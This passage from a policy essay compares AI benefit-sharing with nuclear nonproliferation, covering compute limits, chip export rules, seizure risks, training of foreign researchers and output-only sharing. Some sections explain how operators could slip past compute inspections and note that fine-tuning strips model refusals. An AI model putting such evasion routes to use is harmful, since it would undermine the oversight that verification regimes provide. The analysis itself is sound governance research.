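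Scher and colleagues make less reassuring assumptions. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% of top speed, they calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. A violator could therefore reach the banned level on unmonitored chips, but it would take long enough that the limit is still useful. Enforcing the limit would be harder. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

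Monitored sites are easy to find, but their operators can break the rules quickly. If inspectors came only once a month, as they are supposed to for Iran's highly enriched uranium, an operator with 10,000 chips could finish a banned run and return to permitted work long before the next visit. The draft therefore calls for continuous checks on site, using inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements and reruns of declared jobs. If these checks could not show that the chips were being used within the rules, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

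### Why training size is a weak guide to danger

MIRI set these limits to stop anyone from training a superintelligence. A benefit-sharing clause also has to address the risk that a government will adapt an existing model to help with weapons or cyberattacks.

The longest fine-tuning run in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. At the speed assumed above, that is roughly 5 × 10^19 operations, about a two-hundredth of the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval. The model was small, but the compute needed for fine-tuning rises roughly in proportion to the number of weights in use, so the same training on a model a hundred times larger would still reach only about half that level. The draft's definition of training includes fine-tuning, but runs like these are too small to require approval.

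The MIRI draft counts reinforcement learning as training, but inspectors may not recognise it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful answers more likely. Much of the compute can go into generating the attempts, which is inference. An inspector watching those chips might therefore classify the job as ordinary use of a model, especially if the operator updates the weights on other machines. A limit on total operations also doesn't account for how much ability each operation adds, and training aimed at one skill may add a lot for the number of operations it uses.

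Inference can also make a model more useful. Many models do better on hard problems when they spend longer on each answer or try several approaches, and an operator with more chips can run many copies at once. These methods don't change the weights, so they don't count towards a training limit. Scher and colleagues accept that better use of inference or fine-tuning would be a major risk to their agreement. They argue for acting before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, because controls on inference would have to be more invasive.

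Even the 16-chip limit may allow a good deal of inference. The limit is based on how fast chips do arithmetic, but a large model also needs enough memory to hold its weights. Nvidia's H200 does arithmetic no faster than the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Sixteen H200s would therefore stay within the limit and have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough for the most compact version of the open-weight model Kimi K3, which takes up about 1.4 terabytes. They would run it slowly compared with a commercial data centre, but that might be enough for a single team of hackers.

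Limits on training size are still worth having because they make it harder for a recipient to build a new frontier model, which is probably the most serious use of a large cluster. For smaller jobs, a supplier would have to rely more on vetting the user, inspecting the data and choosing which models its machines may run.

### Conditions on real chip exports

The United States already attaches conditions to chip exports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a scheme in 2024 to approve foreign data centres in advance. Operators might have to give details of their customers and security measures, and the host government had to assure the US government that the technology would be "safe and secure", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The scheme is fairly close to what a benefit-sharing clause would need, though the host government's assurance was only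 a promise.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or the equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements. Even 35,000 of the much slower H100 chips could do 10^24 operations in less than a day, so a supplier could not rely on the size of such a sale to limit what the buyer trains.

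In July 2026 the United States let the UAE government and approved companies, including G42, buy AI chips without a licence, as Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. The Commerce Department cited the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there. Those are reasons to trust or reward an ally, but they are not evidence of what its data centres are running. The United States can also easily attach conditions to licences, so without them more depends on which companies it approves.

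American policy on China's access to AI chips loosened and then tightened in 2026. In January BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review, subject to conditions. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November then tightened restrictions on Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

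The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. The threshold equals about 758 H100s, which could do 10^24 operations in about 38 days at the speed assumed above. The rule is far looser than the MIRI draft, which would require continuous monitoring of a cluster that size. BIS adds together the compute at linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a connected system between buildings. The rule makes an exception for some commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose social media posts.

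The rule also covers later transfers and changes of use, including those made by people who had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already provide this much compute to such customers must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". That threat works best against an operator that wants more American chips, much as the threat of losing reactor fuel worked against Taiwan.

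Citing the risk of diversion, BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. A few days earlier, Malaysia had said it was considering a law to oversee data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*. Such a law could give a supplier a local partner for inspections, but the host could also learn more about machines it might one day want to control.

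BIS stopped enforcing an export classification for model weights in 2025, and the same November rule formally removed it. American policy therefore now focuses closely on who rents large numbers of chips, but much less on who receives the models trained on them.

### If a host government seizes the machines

A government that seized a foreign-run data centre would have working chips and would already control the power supply. The operator could close the government's accounts and refuse repairs, but competent engineers could probably wipe the machines and install their own software. Russia did something similar with aircraft in 2022. After Western sanctions forced foreign companies to cancel their leases, it kept more than 400 of their planes, worth around $10 billion. Russian airlines kept flying many of them for years, despite restrictions on spare parts.

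Seized chips could become dangerous long before sanctions took effect. A site with 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in about three days if the host government had the data, software and staff ready. Iran's Bushehr reactor is safer in this respect because it depends on Russian fuel. A data centre needs only electricity and maintenance to keep running, and the host can provide the electricity at once.

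Licences built into the chips could restore some control. Each chip would work at full speed only while it kept receiving approvals, so a seized data centre would soon lose most of its value. But the licences would have to expire quickly. If they lasted 30 days, the same 10,000 chips would have time for as many as ten runs of 10^24 operations before they slowed down. Daily licences would cut that time to a day at most, but then a technical fault or a diplomatic quarrel could interrupt hospitals and public services that used the machines lawfully.

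Recipients have good reason to dislike such a lock. A 2024 brief published by T20 Brasil, a forum of think tanks advising the G20, called for no remote control of hardware without consensus. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) urged the G7 countries to establish "enforceable guarantees" of safe and durable access to compute and other parts of AI. Durable access is hard to guarantee if one supplier controls an off switch.

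Baker and colleagues describe two possible compromises. One would require several parties to agree before anyone could disable the chips, which would protect the recipient from a single hostile supplier but might delay the response to a seizure. The other would let the recipient issue its own licences from a few known machines while the supplier monitored those machines. The supplier could then see which chips were in use but could not stop them.

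A supplier can also limit the damage from a seizure by building smaller sites. If each shared data centre had only 100 H100s, a government that seized one would need more than nine months to reach 10^24 operations. That might give other states time to respond, unless the government combined the chips with others it already had. Smaller sites would not prevent small jobs, however, because 100 H100s could do as much computation as the longest *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuning run in about 20 minutes.

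## Training people and sharing know-how

A supplier can close a cloud account or let a chip's licence expire, but it cannot take back what people have learned. The danger depends on which skills they learned and where they later work. In nuclear programmes, a few well-placed people sometimes contributed a great deal to weapons development, while many other trainees never returned to their home countries. For AI, courses in using existing systems add little to latent capability, but time inside a frontier laboratory or an account of its unpublished training methods could add much more.

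### Why drawings were not enough to build a bomb

Tacit knowledge is hard to pass on because people have not written it down and perhaps could not. Most people can ride a bicycle, for example, but few could explain how, and nobody learns to ride from a list of instructions. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that this kind of knowledge is crucial to building a nuclear bomb. They concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would have to partly reinvent the weapon.

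The wartime laboratory at Los Alamos supports their view. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a friend not to join because he thought designing the bomb would be easy once somebody had produced the plutonium. The first plan for the laboratory allowed for fewer than 50 people. Less than three years later, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some were purifying plutonium, which the plan had not included, but many were working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

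The Soviet Union then tried to copy the American plutonium bomb from documents. The spy Klaus Fuchs supplied a detailed description of it in 1945. Soviet scientists took four years to build their own version, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Their chief designer had to justify asking for 70 people but eventually needed many times that number. Missing skill was not the only cause of the delay, because the country also had to build a plutonium industry after a devastating war.

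A second American weapons laboratory, Livermore, opened in 1952. Its staff could read the Los Alamos documents, but their first two tests failed, and one left the tower that held the bomb standing. Inexperience was only part of the reason, because they had deliberately tried an unusual core material. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One designer had tried to put the necessary judgement into a secret textbook but couldn't.

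Those designers had a reason to stress experience, because some were arguing against a nuclear test ban at the time. MacKenzie also acknowledges that other countries' first tests all seem to have worked, and that simple designs are more forgiving than the advanced ones his interviewees built. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a 1960s experiment in which Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design but were not asked to build it. MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, accept that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

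The historian Michael Dennis argues in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but will not necessarily stop. Hiring someone who already has the skill saves much of that time. In the 1930s, physicists who wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often needed a student of its inventor to get one working. More recently, Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers about detonators.

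### The Iranian engineers at MIT

Most nuclear training had nothing to do with weapons. Between 1958 and 2006 the IAEA provided more than 12,570 person-years of training, equivalent to about 260 people studying full-time throughout the period. The total is a poor guide to risk because a year of reactor physics counts the same as a year of learning to treat cancer with radiation. The later careers of one group of trainees are a better guide.

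Iran lacked the engineers that the Shah's planned power reactors required. A shortage of experts had already kept the country from using the Tehran Research Reactor for nearly a decade, according to Wesolowsky (2015). Iran therefore turned to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which agreed to accept up to 54 students (Bonsey, *MIT Faculty Seeks Powers of Review After Iran Contract*). The first arrived in 1975 for a three-year master's programme that included practical work on MIT's research reactor. Iran paid more than half a million dollars for extra teaching and space, and the students promised to work for Iran's atomic energy organisation for at least two years afterwards.

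The Boston Globe later traced 28 of the programme's 35 graduates. Nearly two-thirds of the graduates were working in the United States, some for the nuclear regulator or defence contractors, according to the Globe's investigation, which The Tech carried as *Iran's Nuclear Vision Initially Glimpsed at Institute* (2007). At least three had spent their careers in Iran's nuclear programme. Mohammad Zaker ran a research reactor in Tehran, and Mansour Haj Azim became deputy director of the atomic energy organisation. A 1992 report named Azim as the supervisor of a suspected weapons-related site. That year he told a former classmate that Iran was building only power plants.

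Ali Akbar Salehi earned a doctorate at MIT in the same years, but outside the special programme. He later headed Iran's atomic energy organisation and negotiated the technical side of the 2015 nuclear deal. He also visited the United States to recruit Iranians who had studied there.

The professors' accounts of what the students learned differ. Kent Hansen, who had selected them, told WBUR's *For 2 Key Iran Deal Negotiators, MIT Experiences Created A Helpful Connection* (2015) that he doubted the training did much to help Iran make bomb material, because "the technologies are just so wildly different". But Edward Mason, who headed the department, said he had taught a course on enrichment, reprocessing and fuel manufacture. A lecture course would not have enabled anyone to build a centrifuge, and Iran got its first centrifuge designs from the Khan network. MIT's main contribution was probably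 to train a few people who could understand such designs and manage a large technical organisation.

Three graduates out of 35 is a small share, but by Iran's account its centrifuge project began with only three researchers. The number could also have been much higher if the 1979 revolution had not driven many graduates away. The new government at first told them by letter that it no longer needed them. By the time it revived the programme and tried to recall them, many had settled in America.

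### What Khan took from the Netherlands

Abdul Qadeer Khan learned far more that was useful to a weapons programme, although nobody meant to train him for one. A Pakistani metallurgist, he had studied in West Berlin, the Netherlands and Belgium. In 1972 he joined a Dutch engineering firm that did research for Urenco. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at the Almelo enrichment plant, helping to translate German documents about a newer centrifuge.

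Khan returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs for Dutch and German centrifuges, working knowledge of the materials they required, and the names of the companies that made the parts. The names mattered because Pakistan could buy components that it could not yet make. Khan could also tell which substitutes might work, unlike a thief who had only photographed the drawings. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of seeking secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on procedural grounds.

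Khan's case is the closest nuclear parallel to a foreign engineer working inside an AI laboratory. It also suggests that ordinary precautions can help a good deal. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, points out that Khan's Dutch employers had basic security rules that would have ended his spying almost as soon as it began if they had followed them.

### How foreign contacts weakened Yugoslavia's programme

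Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, nevertheless thinks that peaceful cooperation can hold back a weapons programme. He borrows a framework from the economist Albert Hirschman, in which people unhappy with an organisation can stay loyal, complain or leave. Foreign contacts make it harder for scientists to stay loyal to a secret bomb project, because they cannot publish the work and their colleagues abroad disapprove of it. Complaining becomes safer when a scientist has influential friends in other countries. Leaving becomes easier because researchers at foreign laboratories already know who is good. Managers may then distrust their best people, which drives more of them out.

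Yugoslavia is a hard test of this theory because it received so much help. It had three research reactors, and Norwegian engineers taught its scientists to reprocess spent fuel. In 1966 staff at the Vinča institute in Serbia extracted their first small quantities of plutonium. During the 1950s, 440 Yugoslav scientists trained abroad. Most came back, but many of the most talented stayed abroad. By 1961, six of the seven men who had led the country's main nuclear institutes in their first decade had resigned, and four had emigrated.

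Some of those who stayed or returned did not help the government build a bomb either. Ivan Supek, who founded the institute in Zagreb, used his international reputation to campaign against the government's nuclear plans. Dragoslav Popović published a sensitive measurement of uranium-235 while working in Norway, and other writers cite him as an example of careless sharing. Hymans points out that Popović later ran the IAEA's inspections division.

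In 1974, a few weeks after India's nuclear test, President Tito ordered his scientists to build a bomb. Ivo Slaus, the acting director in Zagreb, suspected a bluff and left within a month for a research post at a US Navy laboratory in Washington. The project had made almost no progress by the time Tito died in 1980.

Hymans accepts that bad management was the main reason for the failure and that foreign contacts only made it worse. The government also halved the nuclear budget in 1966, soon after it relaxed controls on emigration, so scientists had other reasons to leave. Hymans expects the effect to be weaker in countries as large as China and India, which can lose many scientists and still have enough.

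Only part of his mechanism applies to AI. Foreign companies can certainly outbid most governments for good engineers. But a nuclear scientist who joined a weapons project gave up a normal career, whereas building a dangerous AI system takes much the same skills as building a profitable one. Leading AI companies also keep many of their methods secret and still attract excellent researchers. An AI engineer might therefore have less reason than a Yugoslav physicist to refuse government work.

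### What different kinds of AI training teach

Courses in using AI are the least risky training a clause could offer. A nurse or tax official might learn to give a model the right information, check its answers and recognise when it is likely to be wrong. Manuals cover the first two skills fairly well, but the third takes practice. A hostile user would benefit from the same practice, but anyone with access to a model can get it without a course.

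Training in building applications goes further, teaching engineers to connect a model to a database, test it on local problems and fine-tune it. Papers explain the methods, but engineers learn through supervised work how to choose good examples and notice when fine-tuning has damaged the model. A team that can adapt a model to treatment guidelines could apply much of the same skill to hazardous biology if it had the data and the weights. The training still adds little risk in most countries, because universities and free online courses already teach these skills. It adds more where a clause also supplies capable weights to a government that has few people able to modify them.

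A secondment places someone in a frontier laboratory for months or years. The visitor could learn how engineers use small experiments to predict the result of a large training run, and how they keep thousands of chips working together. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. Other developers can learn from that figure to expect interruptions, but someone who was there would also know how the team told faulty chips from software bugs. Visitors would also hear about failed ideas, which companies seldom publish. Knowing what failed could save their home country a great deal of compute. Visitors would also know whom to ask when they got stuck.

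A supplier could share training methods without anyone travelling. It could hand over its training code, its recipe for mixing data or a description of a new algorithm, and the recipient could copy the file to every engineer it employs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. One advance, the transformer design behind most current language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about 7.2. With an unpublished improvement of that size, a recipient with 1,000 chips could do work that would otherwise need about 7,200. Sharing methods freely would therefore undermine any limit the supplier placed on chips.

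The Soviet experience suggests that putting a described method into practice might take years, but software is easier to reproduce than a bomb. Unlike a copy of a metal part, a copy of a training program is exact, and it will usually run on similar chips with modest changes. Dennis observes that tacit knowledge often gets built into standard equipment. For example, one method of copying DNA once depended on a technician with "golden hands", and laboratories now buy a machine for it. Free software now contains the know-how for many AI techniques, and AI agents that do research could further reduce the need for experienced people.

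### Researchers who move between countries

Know-how can spread through a laboratory abroad, as it did through Microsoft Research Asia, which Microsoft set up in China in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team at the lab introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train models with many more layers (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Three of the four inventors later joined or founded Chinese companies, so China gained experienced people from an American investment. The fourth moved to Facebook in the United States, which also gained the published method.

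The laboratory is a single case, and it opened long before governments treated AI as a strategic technology, but it is still evidence that knowledge can also flow from recipient to supplier. Bucknall and colleagues also report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. China has been the United States' most frequent foreign partner in AI safety research since 2017. Counts of joint papers do not measure how much the collaborators learned beyond what they published.

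Probably only a few people have the most sensitive skills. MIRI's draft agreement would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, and Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to that research. If the figure were 10,000, training another 100 would increase the world total by 1%, but those 100 might be the first such researchers in a small country. Even 30 secondments could be significant, since OpenAI credited only a few hundred people with work on GPT-4.

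The small total also makes monitoring more practical. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews with researchers, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. A benefit-sharing clause that trained many more people in frontier research would make this monitoring harder. But the draft allows work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars, so a clause could offer training in those without conflicting with it.

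### What partners learn from joint safety research

Joint research on AI safety looks like an easy benefit to share, since every country has an interest in safe systems. The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

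AI safety research is harder to separate from the rest of the technology. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is a safety technique that has also made models more capable. Bucknall and colleagues assessed four areas in which rivals might work together, asking whether cooperation would advance AI generally, help a rival in particular, expose other secrets or create chances for sabotage.

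| Area of joint work | What a partner might gain | A less risky project |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI systems | Details of chips and data-centre security | Confirming how much compute a training run used |
| Shared protocols | Little, if they record what all parties know | A common definition of an AI incident |
| Research infrastructure | Computers and software that also serve other AI work | Software for running standard tests |
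| Evaluations of models | Methods for drawing out dangerous abilities | Tests for bias or false statements |

They judged verification and protocols to be the more suitable areas. Evaluations carry a less obvious danger, because testers try to find the most a model can do. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the idea into their products. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives a hostile developer a score to improve. A supplier could reduce this risk by sharing test results but not the methods, though the recipient would then have to trust the results.

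These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements of what past projects leaked. They also concern rivals with strong AI industries, such as the United States and China. Bucknall and colleagues think shared infrastructure may add little at the frontier because so much already exists. But a country with few computers or engineers of its own could gain a good deal from the same project.

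### Limits on trainees and what they cost

The most direct way to protect a secondment is to give visitors access only to what their work requires. A visitor who studies how to detect AI-generated images does not need to see the code that trains a frontier model, and the laboratory can restrict and record access to its files. Khan's case suggests that enforcing such rules matters more than writing them. But a laboratory cannot restrict casual conversation without losing much of the secondment's value. Colleagues may also avoid visitors, or managers may treat them as suspects because of their nationality.

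Choosing safer training topics has fewer drawbacks. In the 1970s MIT trained 15 engineers from Taiwan, who built an inertial navigator, a device that can guide boats, aircraft or missiles. Protesters feared that the work would help Taiwan build nuclear weapons. An MIT official told The Harvard Crimson that the choice of project "wasn't very important", since the aim was to teach the engineers how to develop advanced industry. If so, a less military device would have served that aim nearly as well. An AI clause could likewise favour medical imaging or crop forecasting over the training of large general-purpose models. Trainees would have a narrower choice of careers, and some of what they learned would still apply to riskier work.

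Limits on later employment are the hardest to enforce. A supplier might make trainees promise never to work for a military laboratory, but it would have little power over them once they were home. One government could threaten to bar them from future visits while another ordered them to help. Regular interviews might reveal a breach, but they would intrude on the privacy of people who had done nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse powers to track researchers.

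Recipients usually want the opposite limit, one that brings trainees back. Iran's two-year service requirement was meant to do this. When Farid Bamdad, one of the MIT students, did not return, Iranian officials contacted his brother in Iran and demanded that Bamdad serve his two years or repay his tuition. Bamdad stayed in the United States and later worked for an American nuclear safety board. Yugoslavia tried to keep the physicist Bogdan Povh by refusing to let him attend foreign conferences, but he left for Germany on a tourist visa.

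A clause that did not require trainees to return home would probably be safer for the supplier, because many of the best trainees would take jobs abroad. But the recipient would lose the people it had joined the agreement to train. Hymans cites research finding that such emigration harms most developing countries.

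## Proposals to share results and services instead

A supplier can avoid many of these problems by keeping the technology and sharing only what it produces. The recipient gets a medicine, a forecast or the use of a model, while the weights, chips and engineers stay with the supplier. American officials proposed a similar division for nuclear energy in 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Russia and Iran later tried a version of it at the Bushehr nuclear plant.

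### How the 1946 plan divided nuclear work

The Acheson-Lilienthal report was an early American plan for the international control of atomic energy. Dean Acheson chaired the committee responsible for it and relied on a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a government-owned power company, according to Atomic Archive's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). The consultants, who included former Los Alamos director Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that inspectors could police dangerous plants run by national governments. They wanted an international authority to run those plants and leave safer work to governments, companies and universities.

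Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* names three problems a bomb-maker has to solve: getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and making that into a weapon. The report calls an activity dangerous if it solves any one of these, either as it stands or after small changes to the plant. It therefore classes uranium mining as dangerous, even though a mine alone cannot make a bomb, along with enrichment, plutonium production and research on explosives. It calls an activity safe if it cannot contribute to a bomb whatever its operators intend, or could do so only with great difficulty.

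The use of radioactive tracers in medicine and research was the clearest safe case, and small research reactors also qualified. Power reactors were a less clear case, but the consultants considered them safe under some supervision because a state that diverted the fuel from one might need two or three years to make a few weapons. Nations would also have depended on the authority for fuel, since these reactors would run on material that only the dangerous plants could make. The consultants estimated that every kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one.

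The Soviet Union rejected a revised version of the plan at the United Nations. Eisenhower revived the idea of sharing nuclear technology in 1953 but dropped the international monopoly on dangerous plants. Under the 1946 test, the authority rather than India would have run the CIRUS reactor.

### The hope of denatured fuel

The case for safe power reactors depended on "denaturing", which meant mixing the fuel with another isotope of the same element. The mixture would still produce power but would be hard to use in a bomb. Chemical methods cannot separate isotopes of one element, so undoing the mixing would require something like an enrichment plant. The consultants warned that new methods might change this and that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed".

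Less than two weeks after the plan was published, twelve scientists from the wartime bomb project, including Oppenheimer, corrected the belief among some of the public that denaturing was a complete solution. In a statement included in the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), they wrote that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety. A state would probably need one to three years to build separation plants and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, but only months if it already had the plants. Denaturing some materials would make a bomb much less effective but still possible.

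Denaturing worked better for uranium than for plutonium. Low-enriched reactor fuel is in effect denatured, though a country with centrifuges can enrich it further. Plutonium from power reactors contains isotopes that make it harder to use in weapons, but the US Energy Department concluded in the 1990s that all of it was usable. Built-in safeguards in AI models are roughly similar to denaturing but so far much weaker, since fine-tuning can usually remove a model's refusals much faster than a country can enrich reactor fuel.

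### Fuel supply and take-back at Bushehr

Bushehr might well have failed the 1946 test, because it makes plutonium as it runs. To address this, Russia and Iran signed a deal in February 2005 under which Russia would supply fuel for ten years and Iran would send the spent fuel back. The United States had opposed the reactor for years but dropped its opposition once Iran had agreed to return the fuel, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bushehr Fuel Loading Commences*. Russia delivered the first 82 tons in the winter of 2007–2008, and the IAEA kept it under seal until loading, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation.

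Iran could therefore get nuclear electricity without enriching or reprocessing anything. World Nuclear News' *Russia delivers nuclear fuel to Iranian reactor* quotes Russia's foreign ministry as saying that Iran would not need its own enrichment plant "in the mid-term", but Iran continued to enrich uranium.

The return of spent fuel has worked much less well than the supply of fresh fuel. The head of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, said in 2026 that about 210 tonnes of spent fuel were still at Bushehr. An opinion piece, The Moscow Times' *Another Russia-Linked Nuclear Power Plant Is at Risk From War* (2026), estimates that such a reactor would have produced roughly that much since 2011, so little or none can have left.

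Experts disagree about how much this matters. Henry Sokolski, in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Something to talk about*, calculates from the reactor's output that the spent fuel contains about 2,100 kg of plutonium, enough for more than 200 bombs at 10 kg each. He cites a 1977 American study of a small reprocessing plant that a state could build in six months. The Moscow Times piece treats the risk as smaller, because such plutonium is poorly suited to weapons and Iran would need complex equipment to extract it. Sokolski's total doesn't measure how quickly Iran could use the material. But the take-back was supposed to make that question unnecessary, and Iran's restraint now depends on inspections and on its lack of a reprocessing plant.

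Bushehr also shows what happens when a provider leaves. Russia began evacuating its staff when the war started in February 2026, and by 13 April only 20 remained, according to AFP's *Almost all Russian staff pulled from Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant* (2026). The reactor kept running, at least in the early weeks. World Nuclear News' *Rosatom staff begin returning to Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant* (2026) reported 25 Russian specialists there that August. A reactor of this type can run for a year or more between refuellings, so its owner has some warning before a fuel cut-off takes effect, whereas a hosted AI model can stop within minutes.

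### Forethought's terms for states outside an AI project

Some AI proposals would divide the technology in a similar way. The most specific is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note by the research organisation Forethought, with a draft treaty attached. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The United States and eight other founding members would develop AGI jointly, and other states could pay to join.

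The draft treaty also makes an offer to states that stay out. A non-member is "in good standing" if it has verifiably not tried to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP without the project's permission, and has not attacked members. That limit is a thousand times higher than the one in MIRI's draft, so a state could keep a substantial AI programme of its own. In return it would receive:

- a share of the project's profits
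- the right to buy API access to models that the project chooses to open up
- the right to trade for products developed with AI
- promises that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and will give it a fair share of newly valuable resources.

Only members would gain the right to buy frontier chips. States that lost their good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

Forethought's main note describes the API access as "cheap", but the draft treaty promises only the ability to purchase it, so a poor country would have no guarantee that it could afford access. The recipient would also have little say over whether it counts as a state in good standing. That decision takes two-thirds of the votes, which are allocated by ownership. The United States would own 52% and the other founders 15%, so the founders could decide the matter among themselves if they all agreed, and nobody could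 decide it without the United States.

Sharing only outputs would not satisfy everyone who wants benefit sharing. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) includes technology transfer and capacity-building as one of its three pillars, alongside redistribution and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities.

Suppose a country of 50 million people wants better treatment for tuberculosis. Most patients need several drugs for months, and some strains resist the usual ones. The country has clinics, a national laboratory and a factory that makes generic medicines, but no AI industry. A provider could help it in at least five ways, listed here roughly from sharing the least AI capability to sharing the most.

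### Money

Forethought would reserve 10% of the project's equity for states in good standing, with half divided equally and half by population. Suppose the project paid out $100 billion in one year and about 190 states qualified. The imaginary country would get about $26 million from the equal half and $31 million from the population half, or a little over a dollar per person. The country might wait a long time for its first payment. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and wants the project to fund runs several times larger than would otherwise happen.

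Dennis and colleagues describe other ways to share the proceeds. Under a "Windfall Clause", AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Under an "AI Growth Bond", a public body would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. Governments could also pay into a global fund, as they do for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

The health ministry could use the money to hire nurses, buy X-ray machines and pay for existing drugs, and could decide for itself which patients to treat first. It would get no AI capability unless the government bought some. Requiring the money to be spent on health would only partly prevent such purchases, because a grant for clinics frees other funds for chips. If the payments stopped, the ministry would keep the machines but might be unable to pay the nurses.

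The recipient has to trust the provider to count profits honestly and to keep paying when voters or shareholders object. Dennis and colleagues cite two discouraging precedents. Only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target in 2023, and OpenAI reportedly planned to drop its cap on investors' returns after promising any returns above the cap to a non-profit.

### Finished products

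Suppose an AI system designs a drug that cures resistant tuberculosis in two months. Under Forethought's terms, a state in good standing could buy it. Dennis and colleagues suggest creating demand for such products through advance market commitments, in which donors promise to buy a product if somebody develops it. This would suit diseases that mainly affect poor people, since companies make little profit from treating them.

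The country's doctors could then cure patients they cannot cure now. Its regulator could test the drug in a trial instead of taking the provider's word that it works. A chemist could work out what is in the pill but would learn almost nothing about the model that designed it. The proliferation risk is therefore very low if the clause excludes products that are themselves dangerous, such as autonomous weapons. The exclusions would need careful drafting, because "products developed with AI" may eventually include most manufactured goods.

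If deliveries stopped, patients halfway through a course would be at immediate risk, and interrupted treatment can help resistant bacteria survive. A stockpile would protect them for a while. Licensing the drug to the local factory and explaining how to make it would be a better solution, and would transfer pharmaceutical skill but no AI. The country would still need outside help when bacteria became resistant to the new drug.

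Some products leave recipients more dependent on the supplier than others. Farmers can save and replant seed from a crop variety that breeds true, so one delivery might be enough. They would normally have to buy new hybrid seed every year, because a hybrid's useful traits weaken in the next generation.

### Answers to approved requests

A provider could instead keep the model to itself and answer questions. The health ministry might send data on resistant strains and ask which existing drugs to combine. The provider's staff would check the request, run the model, review the answer and send back a report. GovAI's list of options has no separate category for this. Dennis and colleagues' nearest example is AI companies sharing technology with scientific institutions to work on particular problems.

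The ministry would get help with problems that no existing product addressed. It could test a suggested combination in its own hospitals, but it could not see the model's other suggestions or why the staff had rejected them. It would also have to trust the provider to protect patients' data and to treat its questions fairly during a diplomatic dispute. If the service ended, the ministry would keep every report but could no longer ask follow-up questions.

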